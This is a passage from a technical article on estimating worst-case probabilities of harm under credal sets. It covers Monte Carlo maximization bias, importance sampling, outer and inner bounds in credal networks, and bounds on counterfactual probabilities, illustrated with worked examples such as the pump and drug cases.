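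The second error comes from the inner loop. Suppose that every distribution in the credal set gives harm a probability of exactly 10 in 10,000, and that the analyst draws 10,000 outcomes from each one she tries. Some runs will have more than ten harmful outcomes by luck, and by reporting the largest share she picks out the unluckiest run. The more distributions she tries, the worse this gets:

| Distributions tried | Average reported maximum, per 10,000 |
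|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 21.7 |

Decadt and colleagues use the same kind of example, in which all the distributions agree, to show that a wider search can make the answer worse. More draws per distribution do help, and with a million from each of the 1,000 distributions, the average maximum falls to about 11.0.

In practice both errors are present, and the analyst cannot tell from the output which is larger. Suppose she tries 1,000 distributions and reports a worst-case probability of 22 in 10,000. If the credal set contains a distribution she did not try that gives a probability of 30 in 10,000, her figure is too low. If every distribution in the set gives 10 in 10,000, her figure is more than twice the true value.

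### Choosing on one sample, evaluating on another

In *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling*, Troffaes (2018) proves a theorem about the second error and proposes an estimator that errs in the opposite direction. He works with minimum expected values, so the inequalities below are his with the signs reversed.

Let p(t) be the probability of harm under member t of the credal set, and p* the largest of these values. From a random sample X the analyst computes an estimate p̂(X, t) for every t, and each estimate is unbiased: its average over repeated samples is p(t). Let τ(X) be the member with the largest estimate. The usual procedure reports p̂(X, τ(X)). The alternative uses a second, independent sample X′ to choose the member and the first sample to evaluate it, which gives p̂(X, τ(X′)). The theorem puts the true maximum between the two averages:

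E[p̂(X, τ(X′))] ≤ p* ≤ E[p̂(X, τ(X))].

The right-hand inequality holds because the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any particular t. Its average is therefore at least p(t) for every t, including the worst one, so the average is at least p*.

For the left-hand inequality, suppose that the value of X′ is fixed. Then τ(X′) is a fixed member of the credal set. Since X is independent of X′, the estimate for this member is unbiased, so its average over X is the member's true probability of harm, which is at most p*. This bound holds for every value of X′, so it also holds after averaging over X′.

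Decadt and colleagues extend the right-hand inequality to a wider class of problems and show that the average error never increases as the sample grows. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with learning from preferences, derives a "maximization bias" of the same kind. There too, the estimate for each fixed distribution is unbiased, and the error comes entirely from taking the supremum.

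The raw maximum is not an inner estimate, because noise can lift it above the upper probability p*. It is not an outer bound either, because the theorem concerns the average over many repetitions, and a single run can fall below p*. The right-hand inequality also requires a maximum over the whole credal set. If the outer loop covers only a list of distributions, the average is guaranteed only to be at least the largest probability on the list, which may be far below p*.

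The left-hand inequality is less demanding. Troffaes notes that it holds however the member is chosen, provided the choice is independent of the sample used to evaluate it. In the example where every member's probability of harm is 10 in 10,000, an analyst who tolerates 15 would see a maximum of about 22 and call the system unsafe. If she ran the distribution that gave the maximum again with fresh draws, she would get 10 on average. Ten harmful outcomes in 10,000 fresh draws would show, with 95% confidence, that this member's probability of harm is at least 5.4 in 10,000. That is also a lower limit on the upper probability, however poor her search was. An analyst who wants to declare a system unsafe should always make this second run, which takes only one more pass through the inner loop.

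### Using the same random numbers

Most of the upward error in the table arises because the runs are independent, and at least one of 1,000 separate runs is almost certain to have an unusually high count by chance. Suppose instead that the analyst draws a single list of 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts each number below p(t) as a harmful outcome under member t. When all members have the same probability of harm, they all get the same count, so the average maximum is exactly 10 in 10,000, however many distributions she tries.

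For the accident chain, she draws ten numbers per simulated chain and lets a step go wrong if its number is below that step's probability. Raising a step's probability can then add accidents but never remove them, so the member with all ten probabilities at 0.5 has the highest accident count in every sample. Troffaes proves that there is no bias when the same member is worst in every sample, as it is here.

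In general the worst member varies from sample to sample and some bias remains. Troffaes bounds the average error by a constant times

(σ + γ) / √n,

where n is the sample size, σ is the smallest standard deviation of a single-draw estimate for any member, and γ measures how far the estimates for different members move apart as the sample changes. If every pair of members differs by at least some fixed amount in this sense, as happens with independent runs that all have some noise, γ grows at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of members. With infinitely many members it is infinite. Troffaes therefore advises fixing the random seed in two-level Monte Carlo, so that every distribution uses the same random numbers. This reduces the error from noise but not the error from leaving members out.

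### A confidence interval that needs a global maximum

The number γ is hard to compute, so Troffaes also gives an interval that avoids it. The analyst repeats both estimates N times with new samples, then computes the average and a margin for noise for each kind. The margin is the sample standard deviation divided by √N, times a factor from Student's t-distribution. For an upper probability, the bottom of the interval is the average of the cross-checked estimates minus their margin, and the top is the average of the maxima plus theirs. At a 95% level, each end falls on the wrong side of the true value with a probability of about 2.5% at most, as long as N is large enough for the averages to be roughly normal.

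Each repetition needs two searches, one for each sample. Troffaes suggests halving the work by finding the member that maximizes the estimate on the first sample and evaluating that same member on the second. The two ends of the interval can then cross, though he expects this to be rare.

The lower end of the interval is valid even if the search is poor, for the reason given above, but the upper end is valid only if each search finds the true maximum of p̂(X, t) over the whole credal set. If searches stop at local maxima, their average may be below p*, and more repetitions won't correct this. Troffaes's proof assumes a true optimum, but his experiments use the downhill simplex method, which moves a small cluster of trial points towards better values and can stop at a local optimum.

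The same proof also allows a method that doesn't need a perfect search. Once the sample is fixed, finding the largest estimate is a deterministic optimization problem. If a relaxation or an unfinished branch-and-bound run gives a value that is provably at least as large as every estimate, the average of such values is also at least p*. The analyst can use these values in place of the maxima, though the top end will be looser.

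### Reweighting one sample

Importance sampling lets the analyst evaluate every member of the credal set using the same random draws. She draws outcomes from one distribution q and, to evaluate member t, weights each outcome by its probability (or density) under t divided by that under q. If t makes an outcome three times as likely as q does, each such draw counts three times. She can then search the credal set by changing the weights, without running new simulations.

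The weakness is that a few draws can carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

measures this. For 128 equal weights it is 128, and if a single draw dominates it is close to 1.

Troffaes tested the method on an imprecise Dirichlet model with a known answer. Five categories have unknown probabilities x1, ..., x5, which add up to 1, and the quantity of interest is

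x1 + 2x2 + 5x3 + 4x4 − 3x5.

The credal set consists of Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities. They all have the same concentration, and each category's average probability is at least 0.1. The expected value is lowest when the fifth category's average probability is as high as possible. That average is 0.6, with the other four at 0.1, and the expected value is then −0.6.

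He drew his samples from the Dirichlet distribution that treats all five categories equally. In each of six settings he used the same number for the sample size and the number of repetitions:

| Sample size and repetitions | 95% interval | Contains −0.6? | Average effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.522 to 4.001 | no | 1.5 |
| 8 | −0.884 to 1.572 | yes | 2.8 |
| 16 | −0.445 to 1.127 | no | 3.8 |
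| 32 | −0.603 to 0.397 | yes | 6.0 |
| 64 | −0.614 to 0.053 | yes | 11.7 |
| 128 | −0.560 to −0.202 | no | 16.0 |

If the intervals really had 95% coverage and the runs were independent, three or more of the six would miss about once in 450 times. All three that missed lie above the true minimum. When estimating a maximum, the same error would put the interval's upper limit too low, which is dangerous because it understates the worst case. In the last row, with the signs reversed, the true maximum would be 0.6 and the top of the interval 0.56.

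Troffaes thinks the misses are partly due to bias in the version of importance sampling he used, which divides by the sum of the weights and is therefore unbiased only for large samples. His theory can account for this bias if the analyst can bound it and widen the interval to match, but he had no bound. A search that stopped short of the true minimum would shift the intervals in the same direction. Even the last row, which took nearly eight minutes to compute, gave an interval 0.36 wide.

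Decadt and colleagues construct a case in which importance sampling never converges, however large the sample. The quantity is greater than 1 everywhere, so its lowest expected value is at least 1. Samples are drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. Each member of the credal set divides this range into equal cells and spreads its weight over half of them, and the set includes members with arbitrarily narrow cells. For any finite sample, some member puts no weight on any of the sampled points, so the estimated minimum is always 0. The estimate would converge if the credal set had finitely many members.

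### Moving the sample towards the worst case

In Troffaes's experiment, the search found nearly the right distribution even when the estimated values were poor. At a sample size of 128, it assigned the fifth category an average probability of 0.586, close to the correct 0.6. He uses this in an iterated method. The analyst draws a sample from a starting distribution, finds the distribution in the set that looks worst, and draws the next sample from that one, using the same random seed. She repeats this until the effective sample size is close to the actual one.

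With 128 draws per round, the effective sample size rose from 2.2 in the first round to 124.0 in the second and 128.0 in the third. The weight on the fifth category rose from 0.584 to 0.600 and stayed there. The three rounds took about five seconds.

Troffaes then computed the final interval in two ways. The full method, with 128 repetitions and a new search in each, gave −0.640 to −0.585 and took another 156 seconds. The short method drew 16,384 outcomes from the distribution chosen in the last round and gave −0.638 to −0.584 in less than a tenth of a second. Both intervals contain −0.6 and are far narrower than the earlier ones.

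The two calculations support different claims. The short method estimates the expected value under a single member of the credal set. Applied to an upper probability, it would give an inner estimate with a margin for noise, and no information about the other members. Troffaes calls the assumption that the worst member will not change a "leap of faith", and suggests checking it by repeating the search on a few new samples. The full method searches again each time, but it still relies on the downhill simplex method to find the global optimum. A high effective sample size shows that the sampling distribution matches the member the search chose, but another member could still be worse. The exact answer was available as a check in this example, but it would not be in a real application. Troffaes also leaves open whether the effective sample size always rises from one round to the next.

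Martin (2025), in *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference*, addresses the same computational burden for a special kind of credal set. For these sets, the upper probability of a hypothesis is the maximum of a certain curve over the parameter values that the hypothesis allows. The usual way to estimate the curve is to run a separate simulation at each point of a fine grid. Martin instead looks for one distribution in the credal set that exactly meets the set's limits on a series of nested regions. He samples from an approximation to that distribution and converts the sample back into a curve. This takes seconds in a logistic regression problem that earlier methods could hardly handle. He checks the method's accuracy against direct calculations in smaller problems but does not claim that the approximation works everywhere, so the result is not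 a proven upper bound.

### When no run ends in harm

Safety analysts often deal with harms so rare that their simulations never produce one. Suppose an analyst tries 1,000 distributions, draws 10,000 outcomes from each, and sees no harm in any of the ten million draws. The reported maximum is then 0, the lowest possible value, even though noise raises the maximum on average. Reweighting the draws would not help, since an outcome without harm contributes 0 whatever its weight.

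She can still calculate a ceiling. If a distribution's probability of harm is p, the chance of no harm in 10,000 independent draws is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.0 in 10,000, which is the 95% upper limit for one distribution. To have limits for all 1,000 distributions that hold together with 95% confidence, she can allow each a 0.005% chance of error, because the chances of separate errors add up to at most 5%. Solving

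(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.00005

gives p ≈ 9.9 in 10,000. This simultaneous bound holds even if the runs share random numbers.

She needs it if she wants to make a claim about each distribution separately, for example to pick out the harmless-looking ones when other runs have produced harm. If she only wants an upper bound on the largest of the 1,000 probabilities, 3.0 in 10,000 is enough. If the worst distribution's probability were above that value, its 10,000 draws would be free of harm less than 5% of the time, so all 1,000 runs would be free of harm less than 5% of the time too.

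Both figures cover only the distributions she drew. Her results would be the same if the credal set contained another distribution under which harm was certain. If she picked the 1,000 distributions at random, she can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of her sampling distribution lies above the largest true probability on her list. Combining this with her upper bound on that probability, she can be 90% confident that at most 0.3% of her sampling distribution lies above 3.0 in 10,000. This result depends on the weights she chose for sampling and does not bound the upper probability.

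Trying more distributions hardly changes the simultaneous bound. With a million of them it would be 16.8 in 10,000, though this would take ten billion draws in total. Rarer harms require many more draws per distribution. To bring the simultaneous bound for 1,000 distributions down to one in a billion, the level mentioned earlier for aviation, she would need about 9.9 billion harmless draws from each. Estimating such a small probability takes even more. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that a probability near 10^−r needs about 10^(r+2) plain draws for an error of 10%, which is 100 billion draws per distribution here. Engineers therefore use importance sampling and related methods that move the draws step by step towards the failures.

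She can cover the members she did not draw by adding a Lipschitz margin L·r, as with the grid for the accident chain. If every member is within a distance r of some distribution on her list, then with 95% confidence no member's probability of harm exceeds 3.0 in 10,000 plus that margin.

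## Credal networks: local search against guaranteed relaxations

A Lipschitz margin uses one fact about a system, namely how fast its probability of harm can change. Often an analyst also knows how the parts of the system depend on one another. A Bayesian network records these dependencies as a directed graph without cycles, with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow for each direct influence. Each node has a table that gives its distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the matching table entries.

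A credal network keeps the graph but replaces each distribution in the tables with a credal set. The ten-step accident chain was a simple case, with ten parentless nodes that all point to harm. Its worst corner was obvious because raising any parameter moved the probability of harm in the same direction.

An invented example with two pumps lacks this convenience. Two pumps cool a reactor. The first runs with probability p and the second with probability q, independently, and the analyst knows only that each probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If neither pump runs, the reactor overheats for certain. If both run, it cools too fast and cracks with probability 0.6. If exactly one runs, nothing happens. The probability of harm is therefore

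P(H) = 0.6pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

### Combining the local sets

Most research on credal networks combines the local sets into a joint credal set called the strong extension. Each of its corners is an ordinary Bayesian network, made by choosing one corner from every local set, and the upper probability always occurs at one of them. The pump network has four candidates:

| p | q | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
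| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.496 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.816 |

The upper probability is 0.816, provided that the pumps really are independent.

The number of candidates grows very fast. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos, 2012; first presented in 2003) considers a network of the same shape in which each of the three variables has four values and each local credal set has four corners. The two parents have one set each, and the child has one for each of the 16 combinations of its parents' values. With 18 sets of four corners, there are 4^18 candidates, or about 69 billion. A larger network in the paper's experiments has 3^69 candidates, or about 8 × 10^32.

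### When exact computation is feasible

Algorithms can avoid listing the candidates only for some networks. A polytree is a network that has no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. If all its variables have two values and the analyst specifies each local set separately, the 2U algorithm finds the exact upper probability in polynomial time. With more values per variable, the problem is NP-hard even for polytrees, although ordinary Bayesian networks of this shape are easy to handle.

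Trees are simpler still, since each node has at most one parent. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) that the problem remains NP-hard in trees with three-valued variables. In *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (2014), they showed that it is NP-hard even when only one variable has three values and the rest have two. Both results concern queries in which the analyst has observed some of the variables.

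Cozman, de Campos and colleagues prove in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* (2012, first presented in 2004) that, for networks of any shape, the problem is complete for a class called NP^PP. Roughly, a problem in this class combines a search over candidates with a hard probability calculation for each one.

The worst-case probability of harm is easy to compute in a chain without observations, however many values each node can take. The analyst starts at the last node and works backwards. For each value of the preceding node, she picks the distribution that makes harm most likely from there on. The best choice depends only on that value, not on how the chain reached it, so the choices never conflict.

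### Changing one local distribution at a time

If the analyst fixes q in the pump example, P(H) is a linear function of p, so she only has to compare p = 0.1 with p = 0.9. In any credal network, the probability of an event is likewise linear in each local distribution when the others are fixed.

Da Rocha and colleagues use this fact in a local search. The search starts with one corner from every local set. It then goes through the sets in turn, tries each corner of the current set while holding the choices from the other sets fixed, and keeps the best. It stops when a full pass brings no improvement, which must happen eventually because every change raises the probability and there are finitely many corners. The idea came from a method by Lukatskii and Shapot, who solve a linear program at each step instead of trying the corners.

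A later algorithm, ApproxLP, also uses linear programs. It fixes the local distributions of every variable except one, solves the resulting linear program, and repeats (Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues, 2015, *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making*). A linear program needs only the constraints that define a local set, so the analyst doesn't have to list the set's corners.

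Both methods always evaluate a member of the credal set, so their results are inner estimates. In the pump example, a search that starts at p = q = 0.9 gets stuck at P(H) = 0.496, 39% below the upper probability, because lowering p or q alone reduces P(H) to 0.144. A search that starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 reaches 0.816 if it adjusts p first and 0.496 if it adjusts q first.

Da Rocha and colleagues report that their search found the exact answer for most of the medium-sized networks they tried. They could tell only because they had another method for computing the exact answer.

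### Passing intervals through the network

Tessem's A/R algorithm of 1992 gives an outer bound for polytrees. It first replaces each credal set with a separate interval for the probability of each value, which can only enlarge the set. Nodes then pass intervals to their neighbours. At a node with several parents, the algorithm multiplies the parents' intervals to get an interval for each combination of their values, then finds the worst distribution that fits all of these intervals. Two further steps, annihilation and reinforcement, tighten the intervals using the fact that probabilities add up to 1.

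In the pump example, each of the four combinations of running and stopped pumps gets the interval from 0.01 to 0.81. The algorithm puts as much weight as it can on the worst combination, which gives 0.81 to "neither runs". It must leave 0.01 for each of the two harmless combinations, and the remaining 0.17 goes to "both run". The bound is

0.81 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.6 = 0.912.

No pair of independent pumps has these probabilities. If the probability that neither pump runs is 0.81, the probability that both run must be 0.01. The intervals don't preserve this connection, which raises the bound from 0.816 to 0.912.

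A/R+, an improved version by da Rocha and colleagues, turns the incoming intervals back into credal sets and combines their corners exactly at each node. This gives 0.816 for the pumps. A/R+ then reduces the result to intervals before passing it on, which can add distributions that weren't in the set when variables have three or more values. Da Rocha and colleagues prove that the A/R+ intervals always contain the exact ones and never extend beyond those from A/R.

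They measured the average relative error of the upper bound on randomly generated networks, all with the same graph:

| Values per variable | Corners per local set | Networks tested | A/R error | A/R+ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The improvement is large but was measured on small samples. In *Lower Bound Bayesian Networks*, Andrade and Sick (2012) repeated the second setting to test their own method. They used 200 networks because results varied considerably between batches of 15. Their method gives each variable an extra value that holds the probability its lower bounds leave unassigned, so an ordinary Bayesian network program can compute valid bounds. The method's average error was 0.08, between those of A/R and A/R+. But they describe this as an absolute error, whereas da Rocha and colleagues divide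 the error by the correct value, so the comparison may make the new method look more accurate than it is.

A/R+ also requires much more computation. According to Andrade and Sick, the work per node grows roughly in proportion to the number of combinations of the parents' values for A/R, but exponentially in that number for A/R+. Da Rocha and colleagues therefore limit the number of corners and return to the original A/R step when a node exceeds the limit.

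Cozman and colleagues propose two algorithms for two-valued networks with loops, both based on 2U. Iterated partial evaluation cuts the network into a polytree, computes an interval that is certain to contain the exact one, and repeats this with different cuts. The overlap of these intervals is still a valid outer bound. The other algorithm, L2U, ignores the loops and passes messages until they settle. In their tests on two standard graphs, L2U had a mean square error of 1.3%, compared with 5% and 7.2% for iterated partial evaluation.

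L2U is clearly more accurate, but no theorem establishes whether its answer is above or below the true value, and squared error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A safety analyst who needs a guaranteed upper bound can therefore use the less accurate algorithm but not L2U.

### Letting one parameter take several values

*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) uses a different relaxation to obtain an outer bound for networks of any shape. The method first compiles the network into a circuit, a compact way of writing the probability of an event as nested sums and products. Each sum runs over the values of one variable, and parents come before their children. The local probabilities are the weights on the branches of the sums.

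The same local distribution can appear at several places in the circuit, and in the network it must have the same weights at all of them. Wijk and colleagues drop this requirement, so an algorithm can work from the bottom of the circuit to the top and choose the worst permitted weights at each sum separately. This takes time linear in the size of the circuit. The resulting bound is sound because the relaxed problem still allows every member of the original credal set.

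For the pumps, suppose the circuit considers the first pump before the second. The probability q then appears twice:

- If the first pump runs, harm requires the second to run as well and has probability 0.6q. The worst choice is q = 0.9, which gives 0.54.
- If the first pump is stopped, harm requires the second to be stopped too and has probability 1 − q. The worst choice is q = 0.1, which gives 0.9.

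The worst value of p is 0.1, so the bound is

0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.864.

The bound allows the second pump to have two different probabilities of running, which the original network does not, and this puts it 0.048 above the true maximum of 0.816. Wijk and colleagues prove that the bound is the exact upper probability for a larger credal network, in which each local distribution may depend on all the variables earlier in the chosen order. In this example, the bound would be exact if the second pump's probability of running could depend on whether the first pump runs.

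Their example shows that the order matters. A clinic wants to limit the probability of denying treatment to a patient with a severe strain of a disease. At most 10% of patients have this strain. These patients test positive with probability 0.5 and show symptoms with a probability v between 0.4 and 0.8. The clinic treats a patient if symptoms and a positive test are both present or both absent.

A circuit that considers the test before the symptoms can use v = 0.4 after a positive test and v = 0.8 after a negative one. The bound is 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07. But with a single value of v, the probability is

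0.1 × (0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v) = 0.05,

whatever v is. A circuit that considers the symptoms first has only one place to choose v, and gives exactly 0.05. Wijk and colleagues therefore also try several orders and keep the smallest bound. This would not help with the pumps, since the example is symmetric and both orders give 0.864.

The circuit also provides a starting point for an inner estimate. Wherever the relaxed solution gives one local distribution several values, the analyst picks one and uses it throughout. The result belongs to the credal set, and a local search can then improve it. For the pumps, choosing q = 0.1 gives 0.816 before any local search.

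### How branch and bound closes the gap

Even then, the analyst has an inner estimate of 0.816 and an outer bound of 0.864, and doesn't know which is wrong. Branch and bound can determine this, even with the poorer estimate of 0.496 from the stuck search.

She splits the problem into two cases by fixing the second pump at either extreme, q = 0.9 or q = 0.1. With q = 0.9, the bound is 0.496, which is no higher than her inner estimate, so she can discard that case. With q = 0.1, the bound is 0.816, reached at p = 0.1. This point belongs to the credal set, so her inner estimate also rises to 0.816. The gap is now zero, which proves that 0.816 is the upper probability.

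Da Rocha and colleagues use the same procedure, with A/R+ as the outer bound and their local search as the inner estimate. Each split fixes one local credal set at one of its corners. If the algorithm fixes every set, an ordinary Bayesian network remains, and the algorithm can compute the probability from it exactly. A depth-first version follows the most promising part first and needs little memory. A breadth-first version keeps all the open parts, which lets the analyst watch both bounds improve but can take an enormous amount of memory.

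The depth-first version solved the test networks as follows, with averages over 35, 10 and 10 networks:

| Values, corners per set | Corner combinations | Parts examined with A/R | Parts examined with A/R+ | Time with A/R | Time with A/R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 2.1 million | 3,357 | 366 | 5.4 s | 0.97 s |
| 3, 3 | 10.5 billion | 254,559 | 7,271 | 395 s | 17 s |
| 4, 2 | 34 billion | 527,757 | 37,144 | 1,511 s | 584 s |

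A tighter outer bound lets the algorithm discard parts earlier. In the last row, A/R+ reduced the number of parts by a factor of 14 but the time only by a factor of 2.6, because each bound took longer to compute. The effort also varied widely between networks, with standard deviations about as large as the averages for A/R+.

For another query on the same graph, the search examined 4,634 of about 7 × 10^23 combinations before it proved the exact answer. The local search had been off by 0.2%, and A/R+ by 1.5%. The three-variable network with 69 billion candidates took almost no time. Still, da Rocha and colleagues say only that they can usually handle polytrees of up to ten variables, and given the hardness results, there is no hope of a method that is fast for all networks.

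Cozman and colleagues split the ranges of the probabilities instead of choosing corners. They write the upper probability as the maximum of a polynomial and replace every product of unknowns with a new variable. This turns the problem into a linear program, whose solution is an outer bound. They then find the product that differs most from its new variable, split the range of one of its factors, and solve the linear program again for each part.

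The time limit was ten minutes for the smaller problems and an hour for the larger ones. For networks with ten two-valued variables, the average gap between the bounds fell to 0.05% after 301 splits. For a 37-variable medical graph called Alarm, with three values per variable, the linear programs were so large that the algorithm completed only about three splits. The gap was 2.6%, compared with 22.3% for a refined form of A/R+. The method failed on a few of the Alarm networks and on half of the ten-variable networks with four values per variable.

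### Errors and times on CREPO

Cabañas and Antonucci (2021) created CREPO, a public collection of randomly generated credal networks, to compare algorithms. The networks have at most ten variables, each with two or three values. Wijk and colleagues ran 960 queries from the collection. An exact algorithm solved 768 and ran out of memory, at 16 GB, on the other 192.

In the following table, a negative difference means the method's average result was too low. Nobody knows the exact answers to the 192 hard queries, so their differences are relative to the best outer bound. Times are in milliseconds and include compiling the circuit.

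| Method | Difference from exact, 768 queries | Time | Difference from best outer bound, 192 queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApproxLP (inner) | −0.0523 | 384 | −0.0529 | 1,154 |
| Search from the circuit (inner) | −0.0432 | 52 | −0.0742 | 71 |
| Circuit, one order (outer) | +0.0018 | 8 | +0.0220 | 8 |
| Circuit, best of 30 orders (outer) | +0.0015 | 827 | 0 | 849 |
| Exact algorithm | 0 | 626 | out of memory | – |

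On the queries with known answers, the guaranteed bound from a single order was much closer to the true value than ApproxLP's result and nearly 50 times faster to compute. Trying 30 orders hardly improved the bound and took longer than the exact algorithm. On the hard queries the extra orders helped more, lowering the bound by 0.022 on average.

Accuracy is harder to judge on the hard queries. ApproxLP's estimates averaged 0.0529 below the best outer bound, but this is the gap between an inner estimate and an outer bound, not a measured error. Wijk and colleagues also tested hepar2, a network of 70 variables, after adding a decision rule and letting every parameter vary by 0.1. Compiling the circuit took 287 seconds, and computing an outer bound took 4 more. The exact algorithm and ApproxLP ran out of memory even without the decision rule. The best inner estimate averaged 0.092 below the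 outer bound, which is again a gap and not a measured error. Wijk and colleagues describe their bound as often nearly tight, but they could check this only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

The ApproxLP figures also conflict with those of Cabañas and Antonucci, who report a root-mean-square error of 0.0058 on CREPO. Root-mean-square error is never smaller than the size of the average error, so the same results cannot have an average error of −0.0523. Cabañas and Antonucci also found ApproxLP 32 times faster than exact computation, whereas the average times of Wijk and colleagues differ by a factor of 1.6. The two tests may have used different queries or settings, but neither paper explains the discrepancies. If the smaller error is right, ApproxLP's average error is at most about three times that of the circuit bound, not 29 times.

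Cabañas and Antonucci also propose an inner method that limits the number of corners during an exact computation. Whenever a set has too many, the method replaces the two closest corners with the point halfway between them. This point belongs to the original set, so the result is still an inner estimate. With at most ten corners, the error was 0.0011 and the method was 87 times faster than exact computation.

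### Belief functions on chains

A relaxation can also be fast and sound but too loose to help. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, tested a relaxation on chains, where they could compare it with the exact answer. A belief function assigns weight to sets of values as well as to single values. Weight on {a, b}, for example, means that the value is a or b but leaves the split between them unspecified. Sangalli and colleagues turn the probability intervals at each node into such weights and pass the result along the chain.

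Sangalli and colleagues prove that one standard way of choosing the weights always gives a valid outer bound, provided the analyst first widens any intervals that it can't represent. But the results were often very wide. In long chains, the intervals were about 40% wider than the exact ones with two-valued variables and about twice as wide with five-valued variables. They conclude that, outside special settings, the method is often too imprecise for practical use.

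Choosing the weights separately for each query by linear programming gives narrower intervals. After one step with eight values per variable, the intervals were 32% too wide instead of 60%. When the initial intervals were narrow, the intervals from this version also stayed narrow along the chain.

The choice of weights needs care, though, as one of their examples shows. Restated in terms of harm, it has a variable with four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. Given these values, the highest probabilities of harm are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The worst distribution puts 0.3 on each of the first two values and 0.2 on each of the others, so the upper probability is

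0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48.

Suppose an analyst assigns weight 0.2 to each single value, 0.1 to the first two values as a pair and 0.1 to the last two as a pair. These weights reproduce all four intervals exactly, and the belief-function formula then gives an upper bound of 0.46. Under these weights, the first two values must share an extra 0.1, although the intervals allow each of them an extra 0.1. The analyst has accidentally shrunk the credal set instead of enlarging it, so her upper bound is too low.

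The poor results on chains are specific to belief functions. The circuit relaxation of Wijk and colleagues would be exact on the same chains, because letting the choice at a node depend on more than its parent's value does not loosen the bound there.

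## Counterfactual probabilities: bounds that close in from both sides

The analyst chooses the local sets in a credal network, but the data determine the credal set for a counterfactual question. A counterfactual compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody observes both.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to a random half of its patients. Bleeding occurs in 30% of the treated patients and 10% of the untreated ones, so the drug raises the probability of bleeding by 0.2. The analyst wants to know the probability that a patient would bleed with the drug but not without it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) calls this the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

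### Why the data leave an interval

Every patient belongs to one of four types, depending on how he or she would respond with and without the drug. Here are three ways of dividing the patients among the types:

| Type | Lowest PNS | Independent responses | Highest PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: bleeds either way | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| b: bleeds only with the drug | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| c: bleeds only without the drug | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
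| d: never bleeds | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

All three columns fit the data, because a + b is 0.3 and a + c is 0.1 in each. The credal set contains the first column, the last column and all their mixtures. The PNS is b, so it can be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. In the middle column, a patient's response with the drug is independent of the response without it, so b is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. An analyst who reported 0.27 as the worst case would understate it, because the maximum over the credal set is 0.3.

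Two short certificates prove the interval. Since a + b = 0.3 and a is not negative, b is at most 0.3. Subtracting a + c = 0.1 from a + b = 0.3 gives b = 0.2 + c, and c is not negative, so b is at least 0.2. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020) automates this kind of argument for problems with a linear query and linear constraints. In those problems the best dual certificate gives the exact bound, and a program only has to derive the formula for it once.

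More patients would not narrow the interval, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug, but other information can. If a pharmacologist knows that the drug never prevents bleeding, c is 0 and the PNS is exactly 0.2. Suppose instead that half the patients carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 60% bleed if treated and none bleed if untreated. Among non-carriers, none bleed if treated and 20% bleed if untreated. The overall rates are still 30% and 10%, but the PNS is exactly 0.3.

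### Restarting expectation-maximization

Real problems have more variables, and analysts describe them with a structural causal model, in which equations determine each observed variable from its causes and some unobserved influences. The analyst knows the equations but not the distribution of the unobserved influences (in the drug example, the patient's type). Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020), in *Causal Expectation-Maximisation*, prove that computing exact bounds in these models is NP-hard even for polytrees. If no observed variable has more than one unobserved parent, the problem can be translated into a credal network. For the general case, they propose expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting models with unobserved variables.

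In the drug example, the algorithm starts with a random guess at the shares of the four types. A treated patient who bled must be type a or b, so the algorithm splits this patient between the two in proportion to their current shares. It does the same for every other patient, uses the new totals as its next guess, and repeats until the shares settle.

A run that starts with equal shares of 0.25 has shares of 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40 after the first round and settles at a PNS of about 0.281. A run that starts with 0.7 on type a and 0.1 on each of the others settles at about 0.266. Each run ends in one compatible model, so the range over the restarts is an inner estimate of the interval. After these two runs, it covers 0.266 to 0.281, about 15% of the true width. The ends of the interval require a share of exactly zero for type a or type c, and a run that starts with all shares positive can't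 reach zero in finitely many rounds.

The general theory guarantees only that the algorithm stops at a stationary point of the likelihood, although the 2020 paper claims that every run converges to a compatible model. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares each run's final likelihood with the known maximum and rejects any run that falls short. Each accepted run then yields a model in the credal set, up to numerical precision.

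### How close is the range to the true bounds?

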